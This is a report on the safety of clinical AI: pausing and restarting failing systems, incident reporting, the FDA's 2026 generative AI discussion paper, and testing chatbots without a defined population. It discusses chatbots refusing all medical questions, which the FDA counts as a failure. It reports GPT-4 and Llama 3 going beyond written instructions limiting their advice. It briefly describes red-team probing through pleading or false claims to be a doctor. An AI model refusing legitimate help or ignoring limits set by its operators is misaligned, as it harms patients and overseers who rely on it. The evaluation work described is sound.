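A pause should not require proof. Suppose a working system prevents b harms a week, a failing one causes h harms a week, and p is the chance that it is failing. Pausing is better when:

p > b / (b + h)

If the system prevents one harm a week when it works and causes four when it fails, the hospital should pause it once the chance of failure exceeds 20%. In a clinic with no radiologist, the software might prevent four harms a week, and the threshold would rise to 50% if failure still caused four. These numbers won't be exact, but making rough estimates in advance is better than arguing about them during an emergency. The University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in 2020 fits this reasoning.

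Pausing a system only for the patients it may harm is often better than pausing it completely. If software designed for adults fails in young children, the hospital can stop it from reading their X-rays and keep using it for everyone else, as long as the software can filter patients by age.

Staff also need to know how to work without the system. When triage software is switched off, the queue it sorted must go back to order of arrival, and someone has to read the scans the software had already moved down. IMDRF warns that clinicians can lose skills by relying on AI, so a hospital that has used a system for years should practise switching it off.

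Schabacker doubts that having a clinician review every result offers much protection, though some hospitals may feel safe relying on this without such a plan. A brief glance at an X-ray counts as a review, and the hospital doesn't learn how often reviewers catch a serious error unless it checks their work.

### Investigating and restarting

The person who pauses a system should make sure someone saves the evidence the same day: the original image or record, the output, the software version, the threshold, and what staff saw and did. An update can replace the version that failed. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Some platforms also delete their data after a month.

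The hospital should then check whether the software made the same mistake with other patients. After the missed pneumonia, a radiologist could re-read every young child's X-ray that the software had cleared since the hospital began using it. This may find children who still need treatment, and it lets the hospital estimate how often the software misses pneumonia in young children. The hospital can send that rate to the maker and the FDA with the incident report.

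The repair depends on the cause. IMDRF mentions retraining the model or rolling back to an earlier version, and a retrained model may need a regulator's approval. Before restarting, the hospital should test the repaired system on the cases that failed and on new cases of the same kind, since a maker can fix the known failures without fixing the weakness that caused them. A short silent trial would then show whether the system works on live data, and the hospital could restart it one ward at a time.

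Some recalled systems are never repaired. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. The maker may have corrected some copies under an open recall but not others, so some hospitals may no longer have the fault. But a hospital should set a date after which it retires a paused system, so that staff don't wait years for a tool that may never return.

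### Cost, confidentiality and liability

More reporting would mean more work for the FDA and hospitals. If makers filed a quarterly report for each of the roughly 1,600 authorised AI devices, the FDA would receive about 6,400 a year, and it has lost many of the people who could read them. Babic and colleagues would limit the reports to quarters in which something has changed, so there would be fewer of them. At hospitals, reviewing records takes clinicians away from patients. Automatic logs and shared reviews would reduce the work, and small hospitals should not have to investigate a national product alone.

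Makers also want to protect their trade secrets, which the FDA removes from public reports. Some secrecy is reasonable because a rival could copy a model, but it can leave the maker as the only judge of its own product. After at least 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, the company told Reuters that it had reviewed them all and found only one real miss. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data and declined to explain fully what had happened in each. The company may be right, but nobody outside it can check. An outside investigator could check using the recordings, the outputs and the software version, without seeing the model's code. Patients' privacy is a stronger reason for caution, because a report about a small child with a rare disease at a named hospital could identify the child. An organisation such as ECRI could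 hold the details and publish only the totals.

Liability may be the hardest objection to answer. A hospital that reports a failure in a child may have to admit that it used adult software on children, and a maker may fear that a report will be used in a lawsuit. Under American rules, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, which offers some protection, but reports are public and can still damage a reputation. Public totals also make a maker that reports carefully look worse than one that reports little. Publishing the number of patients alongside the number of failures would make the comparison fairer and give hospitals the miss rate they need to decide whether to keep a system running.

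## General-purpose chatbots with no fixed population

The steps described so far depend on knowing which patients and questions a system is for. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which produce text in response to whatever the user types. A nurse, a parent and a teenager can all use the same chatbot for questions its maker never tested, so a hospital cannot list every untested group for such a product.

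### Why the usual method strains

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt's *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes a hypothetical language model that helps GPs decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. It is intended for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of the disease. One GP uploads a chest X-ray and asks for a report on possible lung cancer. Another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess (a pocket of pus). The second request is outside the model's intended use, even though the software is the same and the X-ray could be too. Both requests also reveal what the doctor suspects, so the answer may reinforce a mistaken first impression.

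A researcher can test the T-MACS formula for chest pain across the whole range of its seven inputs, but a chatbot accepts any text. Covering 500 conditions in five age groups and ten languages, with 20 ways of describing each, would take 500,000 opening messages, before any follow-up questions. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a passage in which the FDA accepts that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing of a representative sample.

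The system can also change after a test. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists parts that may change, including the underlying model, the maker's hidden instructions to it, the way the system looks up documents, and its safety filters. Many products rely on another company's model, which that company can update on its own schedule, so the system a hospital uses may differ from the one it tested in a silent trial a month earlier.

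Finally, the maker may say that the product is not for medical use. Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, tested whether instructions could keep such models from giving the kind of decision support that the FDA does regulate. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a medical device, and told the models to stay within them. Both models did so for questions about preventive care. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama 3's gave specific, time-critical advice, which the criteria treat as a medical device function.

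Much of that advice was medically sound, and few people would want a chatbot to withhold the instruction to call an ambulance. The finding matters because a written limit did not control what the models did. Both models are old, and newer ones generally follow instructions better, but a hospital should test a limit before relying on it.

### When the public asks

The best evidence on how the user affects the result comes from a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which *Nature Medicine* later published under another title. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling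 an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at naming the condition or choosing the level of care. They scored at least 60 percentage points lower than the model alone at naming the condition, a larger gap than for level of care. Choosing the level of care was hard even for the models alone, so some of those errors were not caused by the user.

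The conversations suggest that the information was lost partly because users often left out details a doctor would have asked about. The models also tended to offer several possibilities, some right and some wrong, and users did not reliably pick the right ones. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was advised to lie down in a dark room while the other was advised to seek emergency care.

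The participants were acting out written scenarios. Someone who is really in pain may describe it more fully, or may panic and describe it worse. The three models also date from 2024 and have been superseded by better ones, so the percentages should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026. Newer models may ask for missing details more often, which would address one of the causes. But a higher score for the model alone would not show that people get better advice, since these models already scored 94.9%. Showing that would require repeating the study with current models and real users.

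### Tests of triage in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 responses. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but across all the emergencies, 52% of its responses recommended care that was not urgent enough. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

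The chatbot's miss rate in real emergencies may differ from the one-half found in the test, because the researchers deliberately included difficult cases and a person with ketoacidosis may not describe it as a clinician would.

The figure may also depend on how the researchers posed the questions. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) points out that the test made the chatbot choose one of four lettered answers. The study tested five newer general-purpose models on 17 scenarios, both in this format and as ordinary messages from a patient. For asthma, correct triage rose from 48% to 80% with ordinary messages. Some models recommended emergency care in their own words but picked a less urgent letter when made to choose. This is a good reason to test chatbots the way people use them. It does not show that ChatGPT Health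 triages safely, because ChatGPT Health was not one of the five models, and one in five asthma responses was still wrong with ordinary messages.

### Benefit in a real clinic

Language models can do better when the user is a clinician and the software controls when and how the model is used. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult in 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool used GPT-4o, one of the models in the British study. It read the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only if it found a likely problem. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

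The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could also make their care look better to someone who reads only the notes. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study.

In Nairobi, unlike in the British study, the patients were those of particular clinics, the input was a medical record, and a trained person decided what to do with the advice. Penda had in effect given a general-purpose model an intended use, so other clinics can ask the usual questions about whether the result applies to them.

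### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

Under the paper's approach, the risk of each function would depend on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, through steering the user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision or entirely alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, gives some of the paper's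 examples.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The FDA would also look at how a whole conversation is likely to develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction. Functions for patients might count as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a harm, as would sending too few.

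Before a product reached the market, its maker would test it in two stages, roughly as medicine tests doctors. The first, benchmarking, resembles an exam. Its ten elements include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and performing equally well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. A maker would use only the elements relevant to its product. The second, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice, with options ranging from running the product on old patient records, through silent trials and conversations with trained actors, to a randomised trial. The maker would have to test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone.

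For questions with no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. If a typical clinician misses one emergency in ten, a product that does the same would pass when compared with that clinician but might fail when compared with the panel.

After release, the maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker does more of this monitoring. It also suggests that companies such as OpenAI or Google could file confidential information about their underlying models, such as the sources of the training data and known failures in healthcare, and commit to announcing updates. Makers of medical products could then refer to the file with the company's permission.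 Filing would be voluntary and, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, would not authorise the model for any medical use.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which functions count as medical devices. For public chatbots, that is the most important question, because if an ordinary chatbot is not a device, none of these tests would apply to it, even if many people ask it about chest pain.

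It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any generative products. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not yet done so, while Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that includes a language model. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative product. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational front end to a fixed medical protocol, so the language model may not be making the medical decisions.

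### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One disagreement is about who is responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to answer for the safety and performance of these products, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. In comments on an earlier FDA request, many providers also said that hospitals lack the resources to monitor AI, according to MedTech Dive.

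Developers can test a model more thoroughly than a small hospital can, and only they know when it has changed. But they may not know that a ward has started using a note-writing tool to suggest doses. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she expects vendors to keep their products working and hospitals to vet them and use them responsibly.

Another disagreement is over whether "competency" is the right thing to test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including developers of these models, objects that the word implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks under a defined intended use. The Chamber has a clear interest in lighter regulation, but its objection has merit. A doctor who passes an exam on one set of topics has usually learned related ones too, and the exam relies on that. A language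 model can pass the same exam and then fail on a question that any doctor would find easy, so its score is weaker evidence of how it will perform on untested tasks.

The Chamber also wants objective criteria for placing a product on the two axes, and no presumption that products for patients are riskier. It argues that a tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a medicine today. That is true, and the axis for consequences could account for it. But the British study gives some reason to treat patients as a special case, because people using the models did much worse than the models alone.

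The proposal to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for monitoring afterward may be the most important for patients. Innolitics strongly supports it, arguing that a study before release covers one version of the model and one group of people, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. The proposal would also save the consultancy's clients money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also notes that monitoring rules may require new legal powers, and that the paper does not explain how a maker should set the pass mark for a product whose outputs vary.

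The case for monitoring is stronger for a clinic's tool than for a public chatbot. If a chatbot has a million health conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in one in 10,000, 100 people receive that advice each week, and about 1,300 would receive it before a quarterly review. In a clinic, someone may learn what happened to the patient. Most chatbot users never tell the chatbot's maker whether they had a heart attack, so the maker has even less information than a hospital that relies on incident reports. A sensible compromise would be to allow more uncertainty only where errors do little harm, or where someone will find out the result.

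### Substitutes for a defined population

If nobody can define the population in advance, developers and hospitals need other ways to find dangerous uses. The table lists five.

| Method | Untested uses it could catch | Uses it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by task | Foreseeable ones, such as a parent asking about a child's dose | Tasks that nobody listed |
| Simulated patients | Vague questions, and conversations that drift to a new topic | Behaviour that the simulation does not copy |
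| Automated graders | Rare topics hidden among thousands of answers | Errors that the grader would make too |
| Sampled review of real conversations | New purposes and new groups of users | Rare failures, and facts the user never typed |
| Restrictions on scope | Uses that the software can recognise and block | Disguised uses, such as a child claiming to be an adult |

*Testing by task* starts from what people are trying to do. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, recommend mapping the user, the goal and each step towards it, for both ordinary use and common misuse. The main danger is a missed warning sign for someone checking symptoms, and an invented or missing fact for a doctor who wants a summary of clinical notes. Most of the researchers work for Google. The paper sets out a plan for testing but gives no evidence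 that the plan works.

Task results are more useful if the developer also knows how often people attempt each task. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's health conversations explain a diagnosis and 0.5% of those are unsafe, while the other 5% are about new symptoms and 10% of those are unsafe. The overall rate of unsafe conversations is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. If conversations about new symptoms grow to 20% of the total, the rate rises to 2.4%, even though the chatbot has not changed. As with reweighting by type of patient, this calculation cannot cover a task that was never tested.

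Testing a chatbot on tasks takes the fewest resources with multiple-choice exams, but Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues regard them only as a starting point. The questions may have been in the model's training data, and real users don't give the chatbot a list of answers to choose from.

*Simulated patients* are usually language models playing the role of a patient. They can withhold a symptom until the chatbot asks about it, which tests one of the weaknesses in the British study. Testers can also try to get the chatbot to exceed its limits by pleading, claiming to be a doctor, or presenting the question as part of a story. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight.

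When Bean and colleagues repeated their study with simulated participants, these did better than the real ones, and their results did not reliably predict where real people would fail. A language model playing a confused patient still tends to write clearly and understand the reply. Trained actors are more realistic but much slower. Developers should therefore use simulation to find faults, but test with real people, including those who are old, ill or not fluent in the language, to judge whether a product is safe.

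*Automated graders* are language models that mark another model's answers against written rules. They can check far more answers than doctors could read. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that graders tend to prefer long answers and answers like their own, and suggest using a grader from a different family of models. In its paper, the FDA expects a grader to be independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the underlying model. Doctors' ratings are an imperfect standard for checking a grader, because two doctors commonly differ by 30–40% or more.

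Rare errors cause graders the same difficulty that rare diseases cause screening programmes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, and a grader flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones. It flags 90 unsafe answers and 495 safe ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. A developer can correct the total for this:

true unsafe share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

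In this example, the calculation gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which is the correct 1%. But if the grader flags 6% of safe answers and the developer assumes 5%, the estimate is 2.2%, more than double the true rate. To measure the false-flag rate to within one percentage point, doctors would have to check about 1,800 safe answers. Innolitics suggests that marking 1,000 reports by hand to set up a grader could replace marking 10,000, but 1,000 would be too few in this example. A grader is more dependable for selecting answers for doctors to review. Doctors who read the 585 flagged answers would find 90 of the 100 unsafe ones.

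*Sampled review of real conversations* is the only method of the five that starts from what people do, so it is the best way to discover a use that nobody expected. Its weakness is sample size. If one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, clinicians who read 1,000 at random have about a 10% chance of seeing one. If a filter selects 1% of all conversations and that 1% includes 80% of the dangerous ones, 1,000 of the selected conversations would contain about eight. Clinicians should still read a random sample of the unselected conversations, because those include the other 20% of the dangerous ones.

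Reviewers can judge only what appears in the conversation. If a man with chest pain mentions only heartburn, advice to take an antacid may look reasonable. Reading health conversations also intrudes on people's privacy, so developers need consent and should remove names and other identifying details first.

*Restrictions on scope* are meant to restore a defined population. A hospital can connect a language model to its records, offer it only to certain staff for certain tasks, and have ordinary software check the patient's age before the model runs. This is much safer than instructing the model not to discuss children, given how easily GPT-4 and Llama 3 went beyond their instructions. UpDoc also restricts scope, by combining free conversation with a fixed protocol.

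A public chatbot can check little about its users, and strict limits on what it answers can harm some of them. If it refuses every medical question, it will also refuse someone who needs to be told that their symptoms are an emergency. The FDA's paper therefore counts excessive refusal as a failure.

A hospital does best to start by restricting the chatbot to a fixed task, known users and patients whose ages are in the record. It can then test the tool locally, run a silent trial and monitor it like any other system. It should also ask the vendor to keep the model version fixed, or to give notice of changes so that staff can repeat the tests. The developer of a public chatbot has to rely more on reading real conversations and testing with real people, and has to add each new use it discovers to its list of tasks.
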